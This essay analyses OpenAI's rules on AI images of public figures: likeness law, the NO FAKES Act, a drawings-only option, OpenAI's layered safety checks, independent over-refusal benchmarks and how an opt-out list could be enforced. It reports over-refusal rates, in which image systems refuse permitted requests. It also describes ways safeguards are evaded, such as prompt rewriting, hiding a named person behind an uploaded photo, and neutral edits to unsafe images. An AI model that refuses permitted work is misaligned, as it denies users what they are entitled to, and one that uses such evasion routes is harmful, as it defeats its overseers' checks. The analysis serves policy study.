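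OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April 2026, so Sora's consent rule lasted less than seven months. In that time OpenAI showed that it could ask for consent before depicting a living person and was willing to give up a good deal of satire to do so.

### What American law requires

American law already requires consent for some uses of a person's likeness. Mondaq's *Is This Real?* explains that the right of publicity protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness, voice or other identifying attributes. The right comes from state law, and not every state recognises it. Some states also protect the dead, and Bernice King noted that in many of them an estate can control a likeness for up to 100 years.

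This law covers only commercial uses of a person's likeness. A typical example is the dental advertisement that used a younger AI version of Tom Hanks. Someone who posts a fake photograph of a senator to hurt her campaign isn't using her face to sell anything, so the senator would probably need another law, such as a state rule on election deepfakes.

Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would give every individual, famous or not, a federal property right in digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness. Democratic senator Chris Coons sponsors the bill with fifteen colleagues from both parties. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes it as an answer to the current patchwork of state laws, although it would leave in place state laws on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025.

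Coons's substitute text, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), defines a digital replica as a new, computer-generated and "highly realistic" representation that people can readily identify as a particular person. An ordinary cartoon falls outside the definition. Anyone who makes a replica available to the public is liable if they know the person shown hasn't authorised it, or deliberately avoid finding out. A liable individual owes at least $5,000 per work. Labelling the picture as AI-made is not a defence.

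The text exempts several uses even when the replica is realistic:

- News, public affairs and sports coverage, if the replica is relevant to the subject.
- Documentary, historical and biographical works, including partly fictional ones, unless the replica creates a false impression that the recording or image is authentic.
- Genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody that is consistent with the public interest.
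- Fleeting or negligible uses.

None of these exemptions covers sexually explicit replicas. The right would last ten years after a person's death, and an active estate could renew it for up to seventy years after the death. King was killed in 1968, so his estate could in principle control realistic replicas until 2038. Albert Einstein died in 1955, so the seventy years ended in 2025 and a teacher could use his likeness freely.

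The NO FAKES Act would make a toolmaker liable only if its product is primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, has little other commercial purpose, or is marketed by the company for that use. ChatGPT is a general-purpose product, so OpenAI could probably keep letting it draw public figures by default, while users who post the pictures would bear the legal risk. TheWrap's *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act* records that OpenAI supports the bill. The limits on toolmakers' liability may help explain why it can do so without adopting an opt-in for images.

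The bill isn't law. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote on 18 June 2026, and its last recorded action was placement on the Senate calendar on 24 June (BillTrack50, 2026). The House committee hadn't taken up a companion bill when Donaldson wrote that month. In a *New York Times* essay, Lourd, who runs CAA, was still urging Congress to pass the legislation.

Even the bill's supporters expect changes to it. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes free-speech concerns from Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla, though Padilla thought the latest version was much improved. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that platforms would have a financial incentive to remove lawful material. A platform that makes no good-faith effort to comply could owe up to $750,000 per work.

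The exemptions may not help much against that incentive. Coons's bill requires a satirist who wants a picture restored to send the platform a counter-notice with a signature that a notary has witnessed in person, and many people would give up rather than do that. The bill does set a penalty of $25,000 or more for each false complaint, which should deter some politicians from reporting every unwelcome picture as an unauthorised replica.

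### Allowing drawings but not photographs

The bill's definition depends on realism, and an image generator could apply the same test. ChatGPT would then draw any adult public figure as a cartoon, painting or illustration but refuse to make a picture that could pass for a photograph. It could also answer a request for a realistic picture with a drawing, a practice known as stylisation, which OpenAI applied to some requests in 2026.

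People treat a photograph as evidence because somebody with a camera had to be there. A user can accuse a senator of corruption with a drawing of her accepting a suitcase of cash, without presenting it as a record of a real event. Allowing only drawings therefore keeps the political comment and removes most of the false evidence. It would also interfere little with the uses OpenAI cited in March 2025, which seldom need a realistic fake.

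A drawings-only rule is easier to check automatically than a ban on deception, because a classifier can estimate from the image alone whether it looks like a photograph. Mistakes also do less harm, because a user whose request is wrongly judged too realistic still gets a cartoon of the right person, which is often good enough.

Some legitimate uses would suffer, including more serious ones than jokes like OpenAI's picture of Karl Marx. A documentary maker may want a realistic reconstruction of a meeting that nobody photographed, which Coons's text would allow if viewers weren't misled. A campaign may want to remove a lamp post from behind its candidate's head in a photograph. OpenAI could make an exception for small edits to real photographs, but its filter would then have to distinguish harmless edits like that one from deceptive ones, such as adding a bribe.

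Some pictures are also hard to classify as either drawings or photographs. They can look like film stills, waxworks, computer-game renders or detailed oil paintings, and a small or grainy copy may pass for a photograph when the original wouldn't. CJR wrote that anyone who spends time online would recognise Cuomo's advertisement as AI at once, but many voters spend little time online. Wherever OpenAI set the threshold, it would block some drawings and allow some pictures that viewers take for photographs.

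Drawings can also hurt people without deceiving anyone. In March 2025 the White House published a picture of an official detaining a crying woman, supposedly an illegal immigrant. It was in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, so nobody would mistake it for a photograph, and a drawings-only rule would have allowed it. OpenAI would still need its rules on hateful and sexual content.

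Allowing only drawings is probably the best of the alternatives for pictures of politicians, because it addresses fake photographs without giving politicians a veto over cartoons. It does less for an actor who objects to any unlicensed use of her face. She would still need an opt-out, or a rule requiring OpenAI to ask her first.

The table shows how each rule would apply to an adult public figure if the filters worked perfectly and OpenAI's ban on sexual images of real people stayed in place.

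| Rule | Satirical cartoon | Realistic campaign scene | Classroom image | Sexual image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanket refusal | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse, or draw an unnamed substitute | Refuse |
| Opt-in consent | Draw only if the person has agreed | Draw only if the candidate has agreed | Draw the living with consent; the dead need a separate rule | Refuse |
| Drawings only | Draw | Refuse, or offer a drawing | Draw as an illustration | Refuse |
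| OpenAI's March 2025 rule | Draw unless the person has opted out | Draw unless the candidate has opted out or the scene breaks another policy | Draw unless the person has opted out | Refuse |

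## How requests are checked, and how often the checks err

That comparison assumed perfect filters, but ChatGPT's filters sometimes allow forbidden pictures or refuse harmless ones. OpenAI has published figures on both kinds of mistake.

OpenAI calls the successive checks on a request its safety stack. In the March 2025 version, the chat model could refuse a request, classifiers could block the prompt, and a last set of checks could block the finished image.

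### A cartoon and a recruitment poster

Suppose one user asks for a cartoon of Emmanuel Macron as captain of a ship built from unpaid bills, and another asks for a recruitment poster for a neo-Nazi group on which Macron gives a Nazi salute. OpenAI allows the cartoon. It forbids the poster because its policies ban extremist propaganda and recruitment material, whoever appears in it.

Both requests go first to the chat model, which decides whether to call the image tool. OpenAI has trained this model to refuse requests that break its policies, so it should refuse the poster in text, without calling the tool, and pass the cartoon request on to the tool.

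Once the chat model has called the tool, classifiers check the text and any uploaded images. If they flag the prompt, the tool produces nothing. This check is useful when a user has persuaded the chat model to call the tool, for instance by claiming that the poster is a prop for a film. The cartoon request contains a president's name, a ship and some debts, so it should pass this check too, and the generator draws it.

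The last check runs after the picture is generated but before the user sees it. Classifiers look for child sexual abuse material, and what OpenAI calls a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a model that can read both text and images, checks the picture against the content policies. The monitor matters most when the words of a request are innocent. The second user might ask for a poster of Macron greeting supporters with his right arm raised, and upload the group's emblem as "our logo". A text classifier could easily pass that request, but the monitor checks the finished picture, which shows the salute and the emblem together.

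A block on names would have stopped both requests at the word "Macron". Under the newer rule, each check can refuse a harmless request or allow a forbidden one. Because failing any one check blocks a request, adding a check should let through fewer forbidden pictures like the poster but make ChatGPT refuse more harmless requests like the cartoon. OpenAI doesn't say which check enforces the opt-out.

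### OpenAI's tests in 2025

OpenAI measured the stack with two scores that run from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The first, not_unsafe, is the share of cases in which the system doesn't produce an image that violates OpenAI's policies. The second, not_overrefuse, is the share in which it doesn't refuse a request that complies with them. Both scores use OpenAI's policies as the standard, so a believable fake photograph that the policies permit doesn't lower not_unsafe, even if it does harm.

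The test prompts came from three sources. External red teamers held thousands of adversarial conversations with the system, some using jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards), and OpenAI turned these conversations into an automated test. OpenAI also generated thousands of synthetic conversations to probe each part of its policies. Finally, it wrote or collected text prompts "reflecting real-world scenarios". For each set, OpenAI reported scores with prompt and output blocking alone, and again with the chat model's refusals added.

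| Test prompts | not_unsafe without → with chat refusals | not_overrefuse without → with chat refusals | Effect of chat refusals per 1,000 requests of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teamers' prompts | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 | 16 fewer violations, 85 more wrongful refusals |
| Synthetic prompts | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 | 6 fewer violations, 69 more wrongful refusals |
| Realistic prompts | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 | 3 fewer violations, 3 more wrongful refusals |
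| Red teamers' violent, abusive or hateful prompts | 0.914 → 0.952 | 0.917 → 0.795 | 38 fewer violations, 122 more wrongful refusals |

On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model stopped about a third of the violations that the other checks had missed. It also refused about 9% of the harmless requests that the other checks would have let through. Wrongful refusals were more common for violent, abusive and hateful subjects, where the checks together refused about one permitted request in five. Political satire often involves these subjects, since cartoonists like to draw politicians as tyrants or with blood on their hands.

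But red teamers choose awkward cases on purpose. On the realistic prompts, the full stack refused only 7 in 1,000 permitted requests, and the chat model's refusals hardly changed either score. A teacher's request for a picture of Nelson Mandela on a worksheet is probably more like the realistic prompts.

The last column of the table assumes that OpenAI calculated not_unsafe over forbidden requests and not_overrefuse over permitted ones. OpenAI doesn't state either denominator, and a different one could change the estimates a lot. If OpenAI divided the violations by all the red teamers' prompts, and half of those were harmless, then 45 violations per 1,000 prompts would mean that about 9% of the harmful prompts succeeded, rather than 4.5%.

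The scores also can't all be simple pass rates for the listed examples. For illicit instructions, OpenAI lists 25 examples from the red teamers and a not_unsafe score of 0.999. With 25 pass-or-fail verdicts, one failure would give 0.96 and no failures would give 1. Presumably OpenAI ran each example many times or used a grader that gives partial marks.

The full stack scored 0.932 on not_unsafe with the realistic prompts, worse than the 0.971 it scored with the red teamers' prompts, even though the red teamers were trying to break it. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which may be due to a different mix of subjects in the two sets. The lower score probably means that about 7% of the realistic requests that deserved a refusal produced a forbidden picture. It does not mean that 7% of everyday ChatGPT pictures broke the rules.

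OpenAI reported separate results for violent and hateful imagery, illicit instructions and erotic content, but none for public figures. So the addendum doesn't show how often the new stack would refuse the Macron cartoon or draw the poster.

OpenAI never published an over-refusal rate for the DALL·E rule either. It had no reason to, because that policy allowed no public figures. To compare the two systems, it would have had to run the same requests through both and grade them all against the new policy. In its DALL·E tests, OpenAI counted refusals but not how many of the refused prompts were harmless, so nobody can calculate how many useful pictures the change added.

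### Wrongful refusals in independent tests

Outside researchers have measured how often image generators refuse harmless requests, though not for pictures of politicians. For *OVERT* (2025), Cheng, Huang and colleagues wrote 4,600 harmless prompts that an overly strict filter might reject, such as one for a bloody dagger in a stage production of *Macbeth*, and tested a sample on five systems. DALL·E 3 refused 51.7% of the sample inside ChatGPT but only 18.5% through OpenAI's programming interface (API). The researchers suspected that OpenAI had set stricter filters for ChatGPT because it served the general public.

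With its stricter filters, ChatGPT gave a safe response to 82.5% of a matching set of harmful prompts, compared with 67.4% through the API. Across all the systems and subjects, Cheng and colleagues found that models that were safer on harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.898 (1 would mean identical rankings).

The researchers tested ChatGPT by hand on 100 prompts per subject, and kept only prompts that another model, Chameleon-7B, tended to refuse, so the 51.7% result doesn't describe ordinary use. It doesn't describe the rule on public figures either. The benchmark's "privacy (public)" category, in which ChatGPT refused 91% of harmless prompts, concerns organisations and includes a request for the visiting hours of Buckingham Palace.

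Some refusals seemed to depend more on alarming words than on meaning. ChatGPT refused to draw a video-game scene in which the player plans heroin-smuggling routes, but accepted a realistic version with criminals in a warehouse. It refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of the harmful ones. Such a filter would hinder satirists, who often need alarming words for harmless jokes.

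Cheng and colleagues also tried rewriting the harmless prompts to get them past the filters. In the illegal activities category, ChatGPT's refusals fell from 74% to 3%, but only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. Removing names from DALL·E prompts also changed their meaning, and anyone counting refusals would have recorded each anonymous substitute as a success.

The benchmark in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-image-1-mini, a model related to GPT-4o's image generator, but not that generator itself. The model was asked to edit uploaded pictures, using 660 images, half safe and half unsafe, combined with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, some asked the model to blur sensitive details, and the rest asked it to add or emphasise something harmful.

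The model blocked 11.5% of the harmless edits, including about a fifth of the requests to blur or soften pictures that were already unsafe. It blocked about 7% of harmless edits to safe pictures on risky themes, and 0.7% of harmless edits to 200 everyday photographs. The rate was also 0.7% on OpenAI's realistic prompts in 2025. The tests differ too much for the match to mean much, but both suggest that wrongful refusals are rare in ordinary use and far more common near sensitive subjects.

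The same study found that gpt-image-1-mini blocked 81.6% of the harmful instructions but only 22.4% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. Its blocking depended far more on the words than on the image. Someone with a crude fake of a wounded politician might well get it improved by asking only for better image quality. Yang and colleagues accept that whether the model should refuse such a request is debatable, since the unsafe picture already exists.

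Whether the model blocked an edit also depended on how the instruction was worded. It blocked every edit with one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those with another, although OpenAI's moderation tool had given both instructions the same risk score. The researchers suspected that a single word had triggered the block.

There is less outside evidence on GPT Image 2, the developers' version of Images 2.0. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated images, found that GPT Image 2 returned no picture for 18 requests, or 0.3%, while Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2%. The prompts Nano Banana 2 rejected included a neutral one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people. OpenAI's model looks permissive by comparison, but it still made mistakes. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (2026), which tests AI tools for designing interactive stories, records that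 GPT Image 2 refused to draw a game map for an escape from a mental hospital.

The study closest to OpenAI's rule is Sony's *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026), which ran 1,809 prompts through fourteen image models in March 2026. Of these, 414 concerned celebrities such as Julia Roberts and Elon Musk, and either named the person or only described their appearance. Others concerned cartoon characters and logos. Across the whole test, every commercial model refused some requests, but refusal rates varied widely.

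Hoag and colleagues treated refusals as evidence that a guardrail was working. Under OpenAI's policy, however, refusing to draw an ordinary portrait of Julia Roberts is a mistake unless she has opted out. Researchers studying how often ChatGPT wrongly refuses to draw public figures would therefore have to judge refusals against that policy and know who has opted out.

### The checks in 2026

OpenAI kept the basic design for Images 2.0 in April 2026 but tested it differently. It used prompts it had designed to produce forbidden pictures, let the model generate the images, and had an automated grader judge each one ten times. It then worked out which forbidden pictures its checks would have caught.

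In the standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 images, and the grader found that 685 of them (22.0%) violated OpenAI's policies. The image check caught 598 of these. The prompt check caught 529, including 60 of the 87 that the image check missed. Together the two checks caught 658 (96.1%), and the remaining 27 would have reached the user.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons and can search the web before it draws. This mode produced so few forbidden images that OpenAI ran the prompts again to collect enough of them. Of 6,944 images, 464 (6.7%) violated OpenAI's policies, and the checks caught 87.5% of those.

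Thinking mode had a lower catch rate, but about 0.8% of its images were violations that no check caught, against 0.9% in the standard mode. OpenAI had trained thinking mode to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture, which left fewer violations for the checks to find. Those that remained may also have been harder to spot.

For Images 2.5, released in September, OpenAI replaced some of the early classifiers with checks by a language model. It also began analysing an uploaded image together with the prompt to spot malicious edits. This addresses the weakness that Yang and colleagues found in gpt-image-1-mini, although no outside test has shown how well it works.

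Images 2.5 comes as two models, Sunburst and Flare. On prompts designed to break its policies, OpenAI found that Sunburst would have shown the user a forbidden picture 1.09% of the time and Flare 1.41%. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%. OpenAI notes that none of these differences was statistically significant, either overall or within any subject.

In the political category, OpenAI reports that forbidden pictures got through 0.35% of the time for Sunburst, 0.71% for Flare and 1.06% for Images 2.0. It doesn't give the number of prompts, but all the percentages in this category fit a set of 282 in which one, two and three pictures got through, too few to rank the three models.

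OpenAI also doesn't define the political category. It puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" under "Other", along with religious satire, jailbreak attempts and several other subjects. In that group, forbidden pictures got through 1.64% of the time for Sunburst and 1.53% for Flare. Readers can't tell how many of the prompts involved real people, or how many involved politicians.

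OpenAI published no over-refusal rate in its cards for Images 2.0 or Images 2.5. Every prompt in these tests was meant to produce something forbidden, so the tests couldn't measure how often the system refuses harmless requests. In 2025 OpenAI had reported both kinds of error together, so readers could see how many more harmless requests each extra safeguard blocked. If OpenAI reduced forbidden pictures a year later by refusing far more harmless cartoons, the newer figures would not show it.

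The scores for different years aren't comparable. The not_unsafe score of 0.971 in 2025 and the safe-output rate of 99.1% for Images 2.0 come from different prompts and graders, so the difference between them could reflect a large improvement or none.

Wrongful refusals may also have become harder to count, because Sunburst answered 77.0% of the hostile prompts with a harmless picture rather than a refusal. The checks blocked another 21.9%. Earlier, *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark, had found that GPT-5 avoided harmful pictures more often than Google's Gemini 2.5, but mostly by refusing.

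A harmless picture is a good response to a request for a neo-Nazi poster. But if the model also removes what made the Macron cartoon biting, the satirist gets a bland drawing that isn't counted as a refusal. To catch such errors, OpenAI would have to check whether harmless requests produced the picture the user asked for.

These figures don't cover Images 2.6, for which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card.

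### When allowing beats refusing

Even good filters miss some harmful pictures, so the case for letting ChatGPT draw public figures depends on how much harm the missed pictures do compared with the good the others do.

Let p be the share of requests for public figures that are harmful. Let f be the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses, and r the share of harmful requests that it stops. B is the average benefit of a harmless picture, and H is the average harm of a harmful one. A blanket refusal that works perfectly produces neither benefit nor harm. Allowing the pictures is better when

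(1 − p)(1 − f)B > p(1 − r)H

Allowing requests to draw public figures does more good than harm if the benefit from harmless requests that get through exceeds the harm from harmful ones that do. Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful, and that the system wrongly refuses 6% of the harmless ones and stops 95% of the harmful ones. If B is the average benefit of a harmless request that gets through and H is the average harm of a harmful one, the condition is 0.9306B > 0.0005H. Allowing the requests is therefore better as long as H is less than about 1,860 times B.

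These values are illustrative, since nobody has published p for public figures. With them, ChatGPT would have produced about 233,000 harmless pictures and 125 harmful ones under the 2025 rule from the 250,000 requests it rejected before the 2024 election. Someone who thinks 125 harmful pictures of candidates in that month would outweigh 233,000 cartoons, jokes and birthday cards should prefer the blanket refusal.

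The threshold moves a lot with some of the values and hardly at all with others.

| Share of requests that are harmful (p) | Harmless requests refused (f) | Harmful requests stopped (r) | Allowing wins if H is below about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 95% | 1,860 × B |
| 1% | 14.4% | 95% | 1,690 × B |
| 1% | 6% | 99% | 9,310 × B |
| 1% | 6% | 50% | 186 × B |
| 10% | 6% | 95% | 169 × B |
| 10% | 6% | 50% | 17 × B |

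The threshold barely changes if the rate of wrongful refusals rises from 6% to 14.4%, the rate on the red teamers' prompts. A blanket refusal turns away every harmless request, so a system that turns away one in seven of them is still far more useful. The decision to drop the old rule therefore depends mainly on how many requests are harmful and how many of those the checks stop.

Over-refusal matters more in deciding how strict the checks should be. On the red teamers' prompts, the chat model's refusals prevented 16 violations per 1,000 harmful requests and added 85 wrongful refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If only 1% of requests are harmful, that is roughly 530 harmless pictures refused for each violation prevented. On the realistic prompts, the ratio is about 100 to one. Chat refusals are worth having only if the harm from a harmful picture is at least that many times the benefit of a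 harmless one. This is quite plausible for a neo-Nazi poster and less so for a tasteless joke.

OpenAI's scores don't give a reliable value for r, because they count only violations of OpenAI's policy, and the March 2025 section on public figures had no clause about deception. For Images 2.0 and 2.5, OpenAI said that convincing political deepfakes violate its usage policies, but it gave no separate catch rate for them.

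The checks may stop only a small share of harmful requests. *FVH-Bench* (2026) tested requests for images that aren't overtly shocking but would help someone do harm. GPT Image 2 refused only 5.38% of them, the highest rate among eleven models. If the checks stopped only 5% of harmful requests for images of public figures, the threshold would fall from 1,860 to about 98. These weren't tests of political fakes in particular, so they suggest the rate could be low but don't give a reliable estimate of it.

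The share of requests that were harmful could also have risen when the rule changed. People who wanted a convincing fake had little reason to ask while ChatGPT refused to draw any politician, and more reason to try once it stopped refusing. A share that OpenAI had measured under the old rule would therefore have been too low for the new one.

The formula slightly overestimates the benefit, because DALL·E's anonymous substitutes were good enough for some users. The old block was also imperfect, so some harmful pictures could have got through even before the change.

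An average H hides the most important differences between pictures, because one believable fake of a candidate could outweigh the rest of the total. Applying the condition to each kind of picture separately makes more sense.

Allowing cartoons of public figures easily does more good than harm, because few requests are harmful and a cartoon that gets through does little damage. Photographs that could pass as news are riskier. If one request in ten is meant to deceive and the checks stop half of those, allowing such photographs does more good than harm only if a successful fake does less than about 17 times as much harm as a legitimate picture does good. A fake that changes votes probably does more harm than that, which favours a rule that allows drawings of politicians but refuses realistic photographs of them.

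## Whether an opt-out list protects the people depicted

OpenAI's filters check pictures of a public figure whether or not the person objects to being depicted. The opt-out is the only part of the March 2025 rule that public figures control, and OpenAI has explained very little about how it works.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

In launch week, it wasn't clear how anyone could opt out. BGR, a technology site, asked where the list was and why OpenAI hadn't announced it before letting ChatGPT draw people. OpenAI's user guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025, last updated on 22 July), links to a form where public figures who don't want the model to depict them "can let us know".

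The guidance gives no details beyond that link. OpenAI doesn't explain there whether an agent or relative may file for someone, what proof of identity it requires, or how long a request takes. It also doesn't specify whether it blocks only the person's name or also uploaded photographs and cartoons. The form may ask for some of this, but readers of the guidance can't tell what opting out would do for them.

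It is also unclear who qualifies. The addendum and the guidance offer the opt-out to public figures, whereas Jang wrote that it was for "anyone who can be depicted by our models". A woman who was briefly famous for a viral video might qualify under Jang's wording but not as a public figure. ChatGPT may also be able to depict more people since Images 2.0, because web searches in thinking mode might help it depict people who barely appear in its training data.

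It is uncertain whether the form still works under Images 2.5. OpenAI doesn't mention the opt-out in that version's system card, in the help page *Images in ChatGPT*, which explains how to upload, edit and report pictures, or in its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. OpenAI doesn't withdraw the opt-out in any of these documents either, so it probably still exists, but a senator looking for it in late 2026 wouldn't learn about it from them.

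OpenAI hasn't published how many people have asked to opt out, how many requests it accepted, or who made them. However, its *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 requests to delete data and 76,626 to correct it during 2024, with an average response time of under 72 hours. Those figures predate the image opt-out, but OpenAI could report opt-outs in the same way.

No public figure is known to have opted out of ChatGPT's images. The nearest examples involve Sora. OpenAI blocked Sora's depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. at his estate's request, and Fortune (2025) reported that talent agencies opted their clients out. The politicians ChatGPT drew in the Tow Center's test either hadn't opted out by then or had opted out and were drawn anyway.

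### Recognising a senator who has opted out

Suppose a US senator called Ann Walker fills in the opt-out form and OpenAI accepts her request. ChatGPT then has to recognise her whenever a user asks for a picture of her, and OpenAI hasn't described how ChatGPT does this.

If a Senator Ann Walker opted out, the simplest way to enforce her choice would be to block requests that contain her name. A simple list would stop a request for "Senator Ann Walker eating soup" but miss misspellings and nicknames. It could also block other Ann Walkers, including the nineteenth-century Yorkshire landowner, whom a history teacher might reasonably want on a worksheet. A language model that reads the whole request could tell the two women apart.

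A language model could also catch requests that describe a person without naming them. A user might ask for "the senator who chairs the banking committee", or discuss Walker for ten messages and then write "now draw her at the beach". A check on names alone would miss such requests, and DALL·E's testers got famous faces by hinting at who they wanted. The language model that checks requests for Images 2.5 could work out whom the user means if OpenAI gives it the opt-out list and keeps the model's information current, since the banking committee may have a new chair after the next election.

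Neither method helps with an uploaded photograph. A user can upload a press picture of Walker and write "put this woman in handcuffs" without naming her. In March 2025 OpenAI built a classifier that sorted uploads into those with no photorealistic person, those with an adult and those with a child, but it didn't identify anybody. To enforce the opt-out here, ChatGPT would have to compare the woman's face with reference pictures of Walker. This is technically possible, since OpenAI had a classifier for famous faces under DALL·E.

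Face matching creates problems of its own at ChatGPT's scale, because a matcher that is nearly always right could still wrongly block enough pictures to annoy a lot of people. As an invented example, suppose a billion of the 3 billion images that people make each week contain one face each, and the matcher mistakes a stranger for Walker once in a million faces. It would then wrongly block about 1,000 pictures a week. If users tried to depict the real Walker 500 times a week and the matcher caught every attempt, two-thirds of the blocked pictures would show somebody else. With 1,000 people on the list, the matcher would wrongly block about a million pictures a week.

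ChatGPT would also have to scan everyone's face to find Walker's. OpenAI forbids its customers to use its services for facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them. Walker could consent when she opted out, but the users whose family photographs ChatGPT compared with hers would not have consented.

Some of the people it wrongly blocked would be lookalikes. DeepBrain AI, which makes talking avatars, automatically blocks celebrities. Its *Can I create a Custom Avatar of a celebrity?* has a section for customers flagged by accident, and suggests that they may strongly resemble someone famous. Walker's sister might likewise have to appeal before she could turn her own holiday photograph into a painting.

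Group scenes are harder because other people have an interest in the picture. If a user asks for the Senate in session, the model can fill the benches with invented faces without difficulty. But a school might upload a photograph of thirty pupils meeting Walker at the Capitol and ask ChatGPT to brighten it. Refusing would not protect her, and removing her would falsify the picture. A sensible opt-out would allow the brightening, so ChatGPT would have to consider both the requested change and who is in the photograph.

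A system trained on photographs could easily fail to match Walker to a cartoon that triples the size of her chin. Most cartoonists would type her name into the prompt, though, so a name check would stop them anyway.

The opt-out will therefore probably work best against users who name the person they want to draw. A satirist has no reason to hide Walker's name, but someone making a fake arrest photograph can leave it out and upload a picture of her. Unless OpenAI matches faces, Walker's request would block many cartoons and miss some of the fakes she has most reason to fear.

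### When a head of state opts out

If a president submits the opt-out form, ChatGPT stops drawing him for all users. A cartoon of him as the captain of a sinking ship would be off limits, as it was under DALL·E, but the president would now decide when the block applied. That would undercut one of the new rule's main purposes, allowing satire, because the leaders satirists most want to draw may also be the most eager to opt out.

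Graves (2025), in *OpenAI Announces New "Guardrails" for Sora Following Backlash over Historical Figures*, worried that powerful politicians could pressure the companies behind image generators to block mockery of them. With ChatGPT's images, they might only need to fill in an opt-out form. OpenAI doesn't publish its opt-out list, so users might never find out why ChatGPT refused a request.

There is no sign that any head of state has opted out, and if one did, cartoonists could still mock them by hand or with Grok. But cartoonists also had other tools when DALL·E blocked images of public figures, and OpenAI still thought the block's drawbacks were serious enough to end it.

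OpenAI could reject opt-outs from people in high office, but it would then have to decide whether that group includes senators, mayors, former presidents or a billionaire who advises the current president. Jang said OpenAI didn't want to be the arbiter of such questions.

OpenAI already makes similar judgements about text. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, people can ask the company to keep personal information about them out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI weighs their privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest, and considers whether they have a role in public life. It would probably refuse if Walker asked for ChatGPT to stop mentioning a vote she regretted. OpenAI has described no such balancing for requests to stop drawing someone, even though a cartoon about that vote is political speech too.

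OpenAI's usage policies already forbid using a person's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity", so a believable fake of Walker breaks the rules even if she has never heard of the opt-out form. On paper, opting out mainly lets her stop pictures that nobody would mistake for real, such as cartoons. In practice it may do more, because a dishonest user can ignore a policy more easily than they can get past a working filter.

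A better design would limit the opt-out to realistic pictures. In *Feature Request*, tong-118, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, asked for a related distinction between traditional fine art and photorealistic images of public figures. Under this design, Walker could block fake photographs of herself while still allowing cartoons, and OpenAI wouldn't have to rank anyone by importance. But an actress who also objects to drawings would get less protection than the March 2025 wording seems to promise, and OpenAI couldn't restore that protection for her alone without sorting people by status again.

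### The burden of opting out

Walker's press office could fill in the form in a few minutes, but somebody there has to know that it exists. Sora's rules confused even the press. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025) said living public figures could opt out of AI videos, while OpenAI maintained that they had to opt in. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* cited an anonymous source who said there was no formal way to opt out.

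Walker would also have to repeat her request at every other developer that accepts one, and new image models appear all the time. Opting out would not affect models that people download and run on their own computers. Someone would also have to keep testing the blocks to know whether they worked.

Opting out is manageable for people with staff. TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI* advises entertainers to act early through their agencies, and notes that King's estate had the resources to pursue the matter. The woman from the viral video has no agency to do this for her, and pictures of her may already be circulating by the time she learns that ChatGPT can draw her.

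An opt-out gives the company that runs it less reason to act before someone complains. In NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after ‘disrespectful depictions’*, one expert says there could be "little legal downside" in waiting, because laws on likeness and defamation vary by state and may not cover deepfakes. OpenAI itself objected to a proposal to let copyright holders opt out of AI training, citing "significant implementation challenges", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character*.

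Even people who know they have a choice often keep the default. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein showed this for organ donation in *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003). They asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. When residents had to sign up to be donors, 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% when residents were donors unless they declined and 79% when there was no default and they had to choose.

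The volunteers made hypothetical decisions about organ donation, so the percentages don't carry over to pictures. But the volunteers were asked directly, whereas a public figure has to learn that opting out is possible and then find the form. A short opt-out list would therefore be poor evidence that most public figures are happy with the rule.

OpenAI could find out by asking a few hundred politicians, actors and athletes, with no default, as in the third group, whether they would allow cartoons of themselves and whether they would allow realistic pictures. It hasn't published any survey of this kind.

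Defenders of the opt-out can cite the same study, because inertia also affects people who don't mind being drawn. Suppose ChatGPT can draw 10,000 living people, and only 2% of them would ever fill in a form to opt out or opt in. Users could draw 9,800 of them under an opt-out but only 200 under an opt-in. Many of the 9,800 people excluded by an opt-in would have enjoyed the attention or not cared, and an opt-out spares them the trouble of saying so.

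Which default is better depends on how much harm it could do to people who never state a preference. The defenders' argument is therefore good for drawings, since one more cartoon does a politician little harm, but weak for pictures that could pass as photographs.

### People who are not famous

In its July 2025 guidance, OpenAI forbids users to edit a picture of "any real individual" without that person's explicit consent. In the next paragraph, it notes that the model can often depict public figures from a text prompt. For these pictures, OpenAI assumes consent unless the person opts out.

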